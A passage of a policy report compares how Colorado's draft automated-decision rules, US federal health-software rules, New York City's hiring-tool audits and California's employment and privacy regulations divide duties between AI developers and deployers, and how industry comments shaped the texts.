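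The Colorado Department of Law (the Attorney General's office) published the first full draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* on 11 August. The draft added a party that the Act does not name, the midstream developer.

Under the draft, a midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the documents that the original developer wrote, and must make them available to its own customers. The department gives the example of a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. A firm in HireVue's position would have to give an employer whatever documents it could get about the transcription software and the language model inside its product, but the midstream rule would not require it to check whether they were accurate.

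FPF (2026) had asked in July for enough transparency to let deployers meet their obligations. The new rule serves that purpose, but the record shows no sign that FPF's letter was the reason. The rule also appears to cite the wrong section. It requires midstream developers to collect documents created under section 6-1-1704, which covers what deployers tell consumers, but the developers' documentation duty is in section 6-1-1702. Read literally, the rule would give midstream developers nothing to collect.

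The chatbot exclusion could have the same result. If the company that made the language model falls outside the Act, it does not have to give anyone documents, and the midstream developer is the first company that does.

In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), dated 3 September, SIFMA asked again whether a bank that adjusts a vendor's product becomes a developer, a question from its July letter that the August draft had not addressed. SIFMA wanted the rules to state that prompt design, business rules, connections to internal systems and ordinary customisation do not make a bank a developer. Under its proposal, a deployer would become a developer only by permanently modifying the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or by materially changing the system's purpose.

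That line is easy to apply, and it would spare thousands of ordinary customers from writing developer documents. But a prompt can do as much harm as retraining. An employer that instructs a language model to score candidates on how fluently they speak has created the test that a deaf applicant fails, without changing the model's weights. SIFMA also wanted the exemption to cover resellers that sell another firm's software under their own brand, some of which might otherwise count as midstream developers.

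The draft left vendors largely undefined. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published with the draft, the Colorado Department of Law observed that the Act does not explicitly address a deployer whose software someone else runs. It asked who should carry the deployer's duties if a staffing agency runs the software, the employer relies on the result, and only the agency speaks to the applicants. The draft suggests an answer in one example, in which an insurer hires an outside firm to process claims, the firm's software denies one, and the insurer has to send the explanation.

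SIFMA proposed the same answer as a general rule, a "single accountable deployer". The organisation that makes the decision, or on whose behalf someone makes it, would owe all the duties to the consumer. Vendors would have to support it with documentation, version records, the origins of the data and material for explanations, and deployers that pass on a vendor's standard disclosures would get a safe harbour. So the main association of deployers in the docket accepted the duties towards consumers rather than asking to hand them to developers.

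### What a developer has to know

Much of a developer's duty covers only what the developer already knows. The Act requires it to disclose "known limitations" and to describe the categories of training data "to the extent known". A developer that never tested its transcription on deaf speakers has no known limitation to report about them, while a competitor that ran the test and found a high error rate has to disclose it and may lose customers. Unless another rule corrects for this, the wording gives developers an incentive not to test.

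The August draft requires developers to describe the types of decision for which their software is and isn't suitable, and to write their disclosures so that deployers gain a "meaningful understanding" of known risks. A developer that withholds something as a trade secret must cite its legal authority and supply enough other information to meet the disclosure duty. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* describes these rules as also covering testing, but the rules don't mention it. In the notice, the department asked whether developers should have to publish their test results, and whether a developer that had done no testing should have to say so. Requiring that admission would remove most of the incentive to skip testing.

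CCIA's July letter addressed another kind of knowledge, a developer's knowledge that customers use a general-purpose product for consequential decisions. It listed facts that should not be enough by themselves to establish this knowledge, including the product's mere ability to make such decisions, customers' questions about using it that way, and published examples that happen to touch on hiring or lending. CCIA's wording does not distinguish one customer's email from fifty emails from recruiters, which would be stronger evidence. The August draft contained no such list.

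The consumer groups wanted a deployer's public notice to describe the system's training data and testing procedures. Only the developer has most of that information, so their request, like the industry's, would have made deployers responsible for facts they do not have.

### Two tests for "materially influence"

Under the Act, software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. In August the department published two ways to apply this test and asked the public to choose between them.

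| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor in the decision |
| If other information mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if the other information played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence that helps the deployer | The person recorded a view before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average | The person independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and expertise to decide |

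Under both options, the state will start by presuming that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it (or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the decision agrees with it. The deployer can then produce evidence to the contrary.

The Chamber's September letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for Standard 2. SIFMA also asked for it, with amendments. On 6 October the department published an interim draft that adopted Standard 2. Jordan Crenshaw, who runs the Chamber's technology centre, described the draft and supported the choice in a further letter for the hearing (Crenshaw, 2026). The adoption of Standard 2 was the largest success for business in the docket.

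The department said it based both options on the wording of the Act, how Colorado law interprets "de minimis", and the input it had received. Standard 2 is close to CCIA's July suggestion of asking whether a person keeps and uses independent authority, and whether other factors carry comparable weight. It is also close to California's rule. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's test is whether a person reviewed and analysed the output and other relevant information, and had the authority to change the decision. CCIA, the Chamber and the consumer groups had all pointed Colorado to California's regulations, the consumer groups as a source of stronger wording on other parts of the law. The resemblance between Standard 2 and CCIA's suggestion therefore doesn't show whose letter mattered.

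The department's later choice between the options is better evidence of influence. The department had committed itself to neither, two business associations asked for Standard 2, and the next draft contained it. This makes it plausible that the requests had some effect, although the department may already have leaned toward Standard 2 when it wrote the options.

The October draft did not include the amendments business wanted. SIFMA asked that the Act not cover an output if other factors played a "significant" role, but the draft still required a "significantly larger" one. It also asked the state not to infer influence merely because a decision matched the output, but the draft kept that trigger. The draft did accept a consistently applied cut-off as evidence in the deployer's favor, which in August had appeared only under Standard 1.

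Crenshaw objected that the trigger "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption covers a trained recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the software by her own reasoning, so it would cover more decisions as the software improved. The objection has merit, but a recruiter who thinks for herself and one who copies the score can reject the same candidates. The difference lies in what each read and when, which only the employer can record. The presumption gives the employer a reason to keep that record. Without the presumption, the Attorney General would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

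### Naming the sources of the data

When a person asks how software reached an unfavourable decision, the deployer must disclose the sources of the personal data used. The August draft required the deployer to identify each source by name, including data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies. If a broker had bought the data elsewhere, the deployer also had to name the original source.

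Business groups consistently opposed naming specific data sources. In July, CCIA and the Chamber asked for broad categories instead, such as employer records or credit reporting data. CCIA argued that names could expose trade secrets and security arrangements and let people manipulate the inputs. In September, SIFMA wrote that financial firms might be unable to name every source, and the Chamber added that many deployers "may not even know all upstream sources". The consumer groups had written in July that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none, because a person can't correct an error without knowing what data the decision used.

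The October draft kept the names. According to Crenshaw's letter, it also presumes that a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf, and any earlier source that a data broker drew on. It requires a deployer that does not hold the relevant data to give the person, within 15 days, a list of every third party that does.

The rule on naming matches the consumer groups' letter, but the request was general enough that the department could have reached the same rule without it. The presumption looks more like a response to industry. Companies had argued that deployers often don't know where the data comes from, and the next draft made that argument much harder to use. If the presumption was a response, the industry letters helped produce a clause the companies opposed, and a researcher who scored requests against outcomes would miss that influence and record a simple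 failure.

There is a fair case for the presumption, since the employer chose the vendor, can question it before signing, and is the only company the applicant deals with. But the August draft had required deployers to disclose sources only to the extent that the developer supplied the information. A small employer whose vendor refuses to answer has far less protection if the state presumes the employer already knows.

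### More time to comply

The rules are to take effect on the same day as the Act. In September SIFMA asked the state to postpone enforcement until 1 January 2028. The Chamber asked for either a grace period or a clear statement that the Attorney General would use discretion at first. In its cover letter to the October draft, the department said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

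Of all the requests in the docket, this one has the best evidence that it caused the department to act. The August draft contained nothing like the statement, the Chamber had offered it as one of two options, and Crenshaw describes it as a response to industry's request. It also asked less of the department than the other option, since a promise in a cover letter does not bind a future Attorney General, as Crenshaw pointed out. The Chamber then asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a published estimate of what the rules would cost.

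SIFMA said the August draft followed several of its July recommendations, including a 45-day deadline for answering people's requests and a rule that notices appear in the languages a company ordinarily uses. These changes are harder to attribute to SIFMA because the draft borrows repeatedly from Colorado's existing privacy rules, and SIFMA itself noted that its members already work to similar deadlines under privacy law. The October draft also confirmed, as the Chamber had asked, that people can't demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores, but the Act already excluded these.

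The department had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft was dated 6 October, which left 20 days before comments closed. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the Attorney General to revisit the rules, complaining of conflicts with existing laws and too little time. Kara Williams, a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Act requires final rules by 1 January. Colorado appears not to have adopted them by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan described California's rules as finalised.

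### One rejected applicant under three texts

An invented case shows how the disputed words would apply. A deaf woman applies to manage a shop in Denver. A vendor's software transcribes her recorded interview badly and scores her 58 out of 100. The vendor has also bought her employment history from a data broker. A recruiter opens a file containing her CV and the score, and rejects her.

Whether the Act protects the applicant depends on what the recruiter did. Both drafts presume material influence because the score concerns the applicant, the recruiter saw it, and the rejection agrees with it. Under Standard 1, the employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the recruiter wrote down her own view before seeing the score. She didn't, so the employer would probably owe the applicant an explanation.

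The October draft gives the employer another way to avoid coverage. If the recruiter spent ten minutes on the CV and found that the applicant had never managed staff, which the job required, the employer can argue that this finding played a significantly larger role than the score. If the recruiter glanced at the CV for 30 seconds, the employer has little evidence for that argument. The Chamber's requested text would drop the trigger based on agreement and make coverage depend directly on the recruiter's authority, expertise and independent review. The ten-minute case would then fall outside the Act, but the 30-second case might still be covered. To act on it, the state would have to find out about the case and establish how little the recruiter had read.

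If the employer concludes that the Act does not apply, it sends no explanation. The applicant may never learn that a score existed, and she has no right to sue under the Act. The employer is the first to decide whether the Act covers it, and often no one else reviews that decision.

Suppose the Act does apply and she asks for details. The three texts give her different answers.

| What she asks for | August draft | October draft | Chamber's requested text |
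|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Each source by name, including the broker and whoever supplied it | The same, and the state presumes that the employer knows the vendor's sources | Categories, such as "application data" |
| Her score | The number, 58 | The number, 58 | The categories of data behind the score, without the number |
| Data that the employer does not hold | No specific duty | A list of every company that holds it, within 15 days | Only the company that supplied the employer directly, within 45 days |

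The applicant can't have her score corrected, because the Act excludes scores. But the score is based partly on the transcript, and if the transcript contains words she never said, she can argue that it is inaccurate personal data. Under the August draft, a successful correction entitles her to a new decision based on the corrected transcript. An applicant told only that "application data" was used would have no reason to suspect the transcript.

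She can also ask for human review. The August draft mentions transcription errors as a reason to correct the software and run the process again. The reviewer should be someone other than the original recruiter where feasible, and may not use ADMT. The employer must complete the review within 45 days unless it can show that a review would not be commercially reasonable.

Business groups wanted these rules loosened. The Chamber argued in September that reviewers should be able to use software, which is standard practice in insurance and finance. A reviewer who relied on the same transcription of this applicant's interview would repeat the original mistake. SIFMA wanted companies to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions if the notice stated the criteria for rejection, and gave job applications as an example. The applicant would then learn that her interview score was too low but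 have no right to have a person watch the interview. However, reviews can take a lot of staff time. If one in ten of an employer's 5,000 rejected applicants asked for a 30-minute review, the employer would need 250 hours of trained staff time. In October the Chamber still considered the review rules more demanding than the Act allows.

### How deployers' duties move upstream

The shop's owner can't fix the transcription or explain why the software produced 58. Yet under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't explain how the software influenced a decision, or can't accurately give the principal reasons. The developer's matching duty is weaker. Its instructions "should" help a deployer work out the reasoning behind a particular output, "as appropriate", so the draft doesn't clearly require anyone to make the deployer's explanation possible.

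The employer has to get the information it needs from the vendor by contract. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned that employers won't be able to use a tool for decisions in Colorado if the vendor can't supply the reasons behind an individual result. Seyfarth, another law firm, expected the rules to demand far more compliance work than the Act alone suggests. A careful employer would therefore ask for reasons, version records and a list of data sources before signing, much as SIFMA wanted the state to require.

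The October deadline for listing third parties shows how such a demand passes from one company to the next. An employer that receives a request asks its vendor, which asks its transcription supplier. If each takes a week to reply, the employer has one day left to write to the applicant. To be safe, the employer needs a contract that requires the vendor to answer within a few days, and the vendor needs the same from its supplier. A rule addressed only to deployers can therefore lead to binding contractual duties for the vendor and the supplier.

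The result may even be efficient, since a vendor can build one feature to explain its scores and offer it to every customer. The Chamber objects that the rule would in practice forbid any system that can't produce individual explanations, including some that might be more accurate than their replacements. That is a loss if the opaque system is better, but an employer can hardly know whether it is without testing, which nobody is required to do.

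In July, CCIA complained that the Act limits indemnification, in which one company agrees to cover another's liability, and asked the department to clarify which arrangements remain lawful. The August draft did not address the request. A vendor can therefore promise to explain a score, but a promise to cover the employer's liability for discrimination may not be enforceable.

The demand also weakens as it moves up the supply chain from the customer. Small deployers have the least bargaining power, but Colorado has no exemption for small businesses, so a single shop has the same duties as a national retailer. Lenient enforcement in the first months gives both less reason to insist on answers. The vendor has to ask the same questions of the company that makes its language model, which may have millions of customers and little interest in one state's hiring rules. If that company refuses to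 answer, the vendor has to explain the behaviour of a model it did not build.

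## United States rules on health software and hiring tools

Colorado has not settled its final text, but regulators elsewhere in the United States have finished five sets of rules on software that helps make decisions about people. Two are federal and concern health care, one covers hiring tools in New York City, and two come from California agencies that disagreed about how much influence software must have before the law applies. Industry won important points in these rulemakings and lost others. Each agency could regulate only the organisations its statute covered, and that limit often did more than any comment letter to determine who bore responsibility.

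### Health-record software

Most US hospitals keep patients' records in software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified developers support care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*. ONC can therefore influence the software used at nearly every hospital by setting rules for a fairly small number of companies. Those rules do not apply to a start-up that sells hospitals a prediction tool and never seeks certification.

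In April 2023, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1) proposed duties for companies that make certified health record software. The duties covered any predictive tool that the software enabled or connected to, whoever had built it, such as a tool that warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis. The company would have to show users a list of facts about the tool, called source attributes, and manage its risks. If another firm had built the tool and the facts were missing, the record software would have to indicate that.

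Electronic health record companies objected to being held responsible for other people's products. Michael Blackman of the EHR Association, their trade body, told Healthcare IT News that the draft seemed to assume that record companies create the decision support, though many of their customers buy it from third parties or build their own (*EHRA takes issue with HTI-1's burdens, competing requirements*). He also wanted a narrower definition of a predictive tool. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft too.

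ONC conceded the main point in its final rule, released in December 2023 and published the following month. The rule covers only tools that the certified developer supplies as part of its own product. ONC (2024) explained in a guide to the new criterion that a tool from a hospital or a technology company is outside the rule "unless or until" a certified developer supplies it. ONC also dropped the duty to flag missing facts, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*.

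Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model from a start-up and connects it to its record system. Under the draft rule, the record company would have had to show nurses the model's source attributes or tell them that it had none to show. Under the final rule, neither company has any duty to the nurses. But if the record company bundles the same model into its product, it must publish the source attributes and manage the model's risks.

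The distinction is sensible because a company that supplies a tool has chosen it and can refuse to sell it until the maker provides the required information. A company whose software merely accepts a connection may never have heard of the maker. But a company could have met the draft's least burdensome requirement, a notice that information was missing, without knowing anything about the tool. The notice would have shown hospitals which of their tools lacked documentation. The final rule also gives health record companies a mild reason to let customers connect outside tools instead of bundling them.

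The companies lost on other points in the same rule. The number of source attributes for predictive tools rose from 14 in the draft to 31 in the final rule, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements*, although part of that rise may come from how the two texts divide and count them. ONC also added a continuing duty to keep the tools' documentation and risk management up to date, which Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) notes was not in the draft. ONC said the duty was meant to ensure that the new criterion achieved its purpose. The EHR Association said that even the reduced work would be daunting in the time allowed.

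ONC narrowed the rule's scope, as companies wanted, but asked for more from every company still covered. The evidence that letters caused the narrowing is fairly good, because the objection was specific, the final wording addresses it directly, and the change runs against the agency's general wish for more disclosure. The longer list of attributes is harder to trace to any one group.

### The repeal of the AI model card

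ONC's requirement took effect on 1 January 2025 and will last less than two years. In December 2025 the agency proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the source attributes, which the agency by then called the AI model card, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page on the proposal.

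A large majority of the comments to ONC about removing the card opposed the removal, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on Nonalgorithmic, a blog on AI in health care. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. Some commenters said its main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, so the number of doctors who opened it was a poor measure of its value.

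ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. The agency removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and put off its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing the exchange of health data. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back. However, ONC adopted its AI changes as proposed. From 28 December, certified developers will no longer have to provide the model card or apply risk management to their predictive tools.

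Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule. HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

The outcome is evidence that the number of letters does not decide a rule. Commenters saved 20 criteria, which suggests that ONC was willing to be persuaded, but it removed the model card even though opponents of the removal were in the majority. By contrast, the EHR Association (2026), which represents record companies, was pleased that ONC had adopted recommendations it made "both before and during the rulemaking process", though it did not say whether the model card was among them. The final rule, ONC's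 *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), credits suggestions received through "informal engagements" as well as formal comments. Some of the case for HTI-5 was therefore probably made before there was a draft, in conversations that the docket may not record.

The first reason is also not enough to justify ONC's decision. If doctors ignore a card on a night shift, ONC could have stopped requiring it on their screens but still required developers to give it to the hospital. That would have kept most of the benefits the commenters described, probably at a lower cost. A hospital that wants the 31 facts now has to ask for them in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and small clinics are the least able to insist on this.

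### Hospitals' duty not to discriminate

The non-discrimination rule ONC relied on puts its duties on hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the Office for Civil Rights, another part of HHS, enforces it. In August 2022 HHS proposed a single sentence on software, which barred organisations covered by the law from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. The proposal added that a hospital would not be liable for an algorithm it had not developed, but could be liable for decisions it made by relying on one.

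Hospitals and insurers replied that they typically relied on developers for these tools and wanted to know what steps they had to take, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Others said it is hard for a buyer to tell whether a tool contains a discriminatory feature.

In the final rule, HHS (2024) kept the general prohibition and answered the request for clarity by adding two obligations. Each covered organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that HHS added both obligations in response to comments. The obligations took effect in May 2025.

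The rule also expanded from "clinical algorithms" to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI. One such formula is the old equation for estimating kidney function, which adjusted the result upwards for Black patients and could delay their transplant referrals. The rule still did not cover software for billing, scheduling or managing buildings.

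The hospitals had not asked for more duties, but the "reasonable efforts" standard gave them some protection. HHS said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, whether it had used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools. A rural clinic that uses a standard tool as instructed has less to do than a teaching hospital that retrained one.

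No comment letter could have moved this duty to developers, because the statute applies to organisations that receive federal money for health programmes. A company that only sells software to a hospital generally isn't one. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* therefore advises hospitals to do their own checks on developers' tools before using them on patients. A developer that does receive federal money, for example because it also runs a clinic, can be covered by the rule.

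HTI-1 and the Section 1557 rule complemented each other reasonably well in 2025. Section 1557 required hospitals to look for tools that use race or disability as an input, and HTI-1 required developers to publish the inputs of tools inside hospital record systems. HTI-5 removes the developers' duty and cites the hospitals' duty as a reason. Without the published inputs, a hospital will have more trouble identifying the tools it has to examine, and it can more easily argue that it could not reasonably have known what they use. Many tools inside record systems also escape FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so the hospital's duty is the only one left for those tools.

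The duty to identify tools would also miss some of the most troublesome software. A transcription model that fails on deaf patients takes only sound as input, not disability, so the rule would not require a hospital to list it. The general prohibition still applies if the hospital uses the model to make decisions about care.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to interpret.

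The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's first draft, in September 2022, gave the phrase three possible meanings: the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule or modify a conclusion reached another way. The department's notice of adoption (2023) kept the three-part test but removed "or modify".

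In ordinary English, a score can substantially assist a decision without counting for more than every other factor. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, a manager's interview 40 per cent and the CV 20 per cent. The law does not apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. It would apply if the employer raised the score's weight to 41 per cent and cut the CV's to 19 per cent. Civil rights groups objected to this narrow reading. But most of the narrowing was already in the first draft, so the letters on that draft can't have caused it. Earlier conversations with employers, if there were any, could have caused it, and so could the department's wish for a test it could apply.

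Not all the changes in later drafts favoured industry. The department had proposed to cover only machine-learning tools whose developers refined them in particular ways, such as testing them on data held back from training. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* reports that the final rules dropped this condition and so covered more tools. The software trade association BSA argued that independent audits were not yet feasible because the auditing profession was too new. The law required an independent auditor, and the department tightened its definition of independence between drafts to exclude anyone who had helped to build or distribute the tool or had a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The department told CIO Dive that comments at the second public hearing led to changes in the final rules.

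The rules let a vendor commission the audit, which can save a lot of duplicated work because one auditor can test the tool on pooled data from many employers. An employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employer is still responsible for compliance, and if the vendor's audit is out of date or the summary is missing, the city fines the employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. The city's law does not require vendors to provide an audit, though they have a commercial reason to.

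If 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women pass the screen, the selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent and the women's impact ratio is 0.70. That is below the four-fifths benchmark, but the law sets no minimum. The employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although the figure could help a rejected applicant who sues under other laws. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. They don't have to test for disability, so an audit of a scored video interview could miss the kind of failure that the Intuit applicant alleges.

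Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, since an employer might use no such tool or might have decided that its tool doesn't outweigh its other criteria. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply has no duty to say so or explain why.

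The city has done little to check whether employers comply. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Both studies suggest that the narrow definition and the weak enforcement reinforce each other. An employer that interprets the definition in its own favor is unlikely to be challenged.

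### California's employment rules

California's Civil Rights Council writes the rules under the state's employment discrimination law. It had been working on rules for automated tools since at least 2022 and published its formal proposal in May 2024. Its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) starts from the existing ban on discrimination. The council maintained throughout that it was explaining how an old law applies to new tools. That made it hard for companies to argue that the duties themselves were too heavy, because the legislature had imposed them decades earlier.

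Vendors had the most at stake in the definition of an "agent". The rules define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, such as recruiting or screening applicants, including when automated software does part of the work. The law treats an employer's agent as an employer. The definition is consistent with a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees. A vendor that screens applicants for a client can therefore be liable alongside that client. A company that only licenses a language model to the vendor probably isn't an agent, because its role is much further from the employer's traditional functions.

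The council received more than forty comment letters from businesses, non-profits and others, according to the employment law firm Ogletree. In *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), writing for the employer-side law firm Littler, judge the final rules less burdensome than the first draft. However, the council kept the definition of an agent, and the rules still cover a system that merely "facilitates" a human decision. Employers must keep their data from these systems for four years.

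Under the final text, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when someone brings a claim or an employer defends itself. Waddell and colleagues list testing among the requirements, which is slightly too strong, because failing to test does not by itself break the rules. An employer that never tests will have a harder time in court, though. Employers and vendors can agree on who runs the test, and both have a reason to want it done, since either could be the defendant.

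The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced final approval in June 2025, and the rules took effect that October. Of the five sets of rules, this one is the clearest loss for industry on the questions that matter most to vendors. The court decision, which the council could hardly have contradicted, may have influenced that outcome more than the letters from industry's opponents did.

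### California's privacy rules

A second California agency took up the same kind of software at about the same time and ended with a much higher threshold. The state's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the term. The agency's November 2024 proposal covered technology that uses computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Under an earlier version, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss would have been using the technology.

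Business groups objected to the third part of the definition. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) said the draft exceeded the California Privacy Protection Agency's authority and intruded on work the legislature and the governor were doing. Another commenter, whose letter the agency published, argued in more detail that the legislature had authorised rules on automated decisions, and that a decision a person makes with a computer's help is a human one. The commenter also traced the statute's phrase to European privacy law.

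In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced the definition. The new one covers a technology only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person is involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The agency made no further substantive changes after another round of comments, according to its *Draft Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). Businesses must comply with this part of the rules from 1 January 2027.

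The order of events suggests that business influenced the text. The draft contained a broad phrase, industry letters objected to it, and the next version omitted it. But Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency in April 2025 with concerns about the draft's costs and consequences, as some legislators had already done. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes its changes to "public comments and further consideration", which could refer to pressure from business or from elected officials.

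The agency also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence. One commenter warned that companies would claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, because the rules cover any technology that does what the definition describes, whatever it is called. It said it had removed the references "to further simplify implementation at this time".

That answer deals with the deployer who tries to relabel a tool, but the deletion mattered more to developers. The rules contain one clause aimed at them. A business that trains this kind of software on personal information and supplies it to another business for significant decisions must give the second business the facts it needs for its own risk assessment. The 2024 draft had extended that clause to AI in general, but the final version is unlikely to cover the maker of a general-purpose language model that somebody else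 turns into a hiring tool. The agency also dropped a proposed right for people to refuse the use of their data for training, which would have applied to developers too.

The remaining duties belong mostly to the business that uses the software. It must give notice beforehand, explain how the system reached its output if someone asks, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can change the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the privacy statute covers only companies with about $28 million in annual revenue, or data on at least 100,000 people or households, or most of their income from selling data. The rules therefore don't apply to most small deployers. An employer also doesn't have to offer an opt-out from a tool it uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer is the first to judge whether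 the tool meets those conditions, even though it may not be able to examine the software.

### How a concession travels

The thresholds in these rules can be compared by applying them to a hypothetical employer. In hiring decisions, it gives the software 40 per cent of the weight, the manager's interview 40 per cent and the CV 20 per cent. A trained manager reads everything and can reject the software's recommendation.

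| Rule | What brings a tool within the rule | This employer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, final | The score outweighs every other criterion, stands alone, or overrules other conclusions | Outside |
| California privacy, 2024 draft | The tool substantially facilitates a human decision | Probably inside |
| California privacy, final | The tool replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Outside |
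| California employment, final | The tool makes or facilitates a decision | Inside |

California's two agencies therefore treat the same tool differently. The privacy rules would not require the employer to tell the applicant about the software, but she could sue both the employer and the vendor if the software discriminated against her. Without that notice, she may have trouble learning that she has a claim.

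Companies that write to another regulator can choose which of these texts to cite as a model. When Colorado asked for views in 2026, technology and business associations pointed it to the California privacy agency's threshold, and the standard in Colorado's October draft resembles California's test of human involvement. California's employment rules, from the same year as the privacy agency's, would have supported a broader reading.

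The idea came to California from European privacy law, which gives people rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The letter about the origin of the statutory phrase used that history to push for a narrower rule, arguing that Californians had meant something similar by their own phrase. The limit then became part of an agency's definition, and later an example for Colorado. New York adopted its narrow reading before California did, but California could have reached its wording without New York's example.

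A company that cites one government's concession in another government's rulemaking no longer has to show that the narrower wording works, and an official who adopts the wording can point to a precedent if anyone complains. Matching rules also benefit the public, since an employer that operates in several states can run one compliance process instead of five. Consumer groups cite precedents from other governments too, as they did in Colorado.

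The reason for California's concession tends to get lost when others copy it. The state's agency was interpreting a statute that referred only to automated decision-making and left the term undefined, and it was simplifying its rules for the time being. Colorado's statute covers software that materially influences a decision, which a tool can do without replacing anyone. A regulator who adopts California's test is therefore using an answer to a different legal question, and that answer may be temporary.

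In HTI-5, ONC cited the hospitals' duty under Section 1557 as a reason to relieve developers of theirs, although HHS had placed that duty on hospitals because the statute gave it little authority over developers. Each agency could defend its decision under its own statute. The nurse with the sepsis alert works under both rules, and from 28 December neither will require the company that built the alert to tell her hospital how it was tested.

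## European Union consultations on general-purpose AI models

US agencies could regulate only the organisations their statutes covered, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers every party in the supply chain. Companies in Brussels have therefore argued mostly about which category they belong to. A company that retrains another firm's model might count as a customer or as the maker of a new model, depending on a numerical threshold that the European Commission rewrote after consulting the public in 2025.

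### How the AI Act divides the duties

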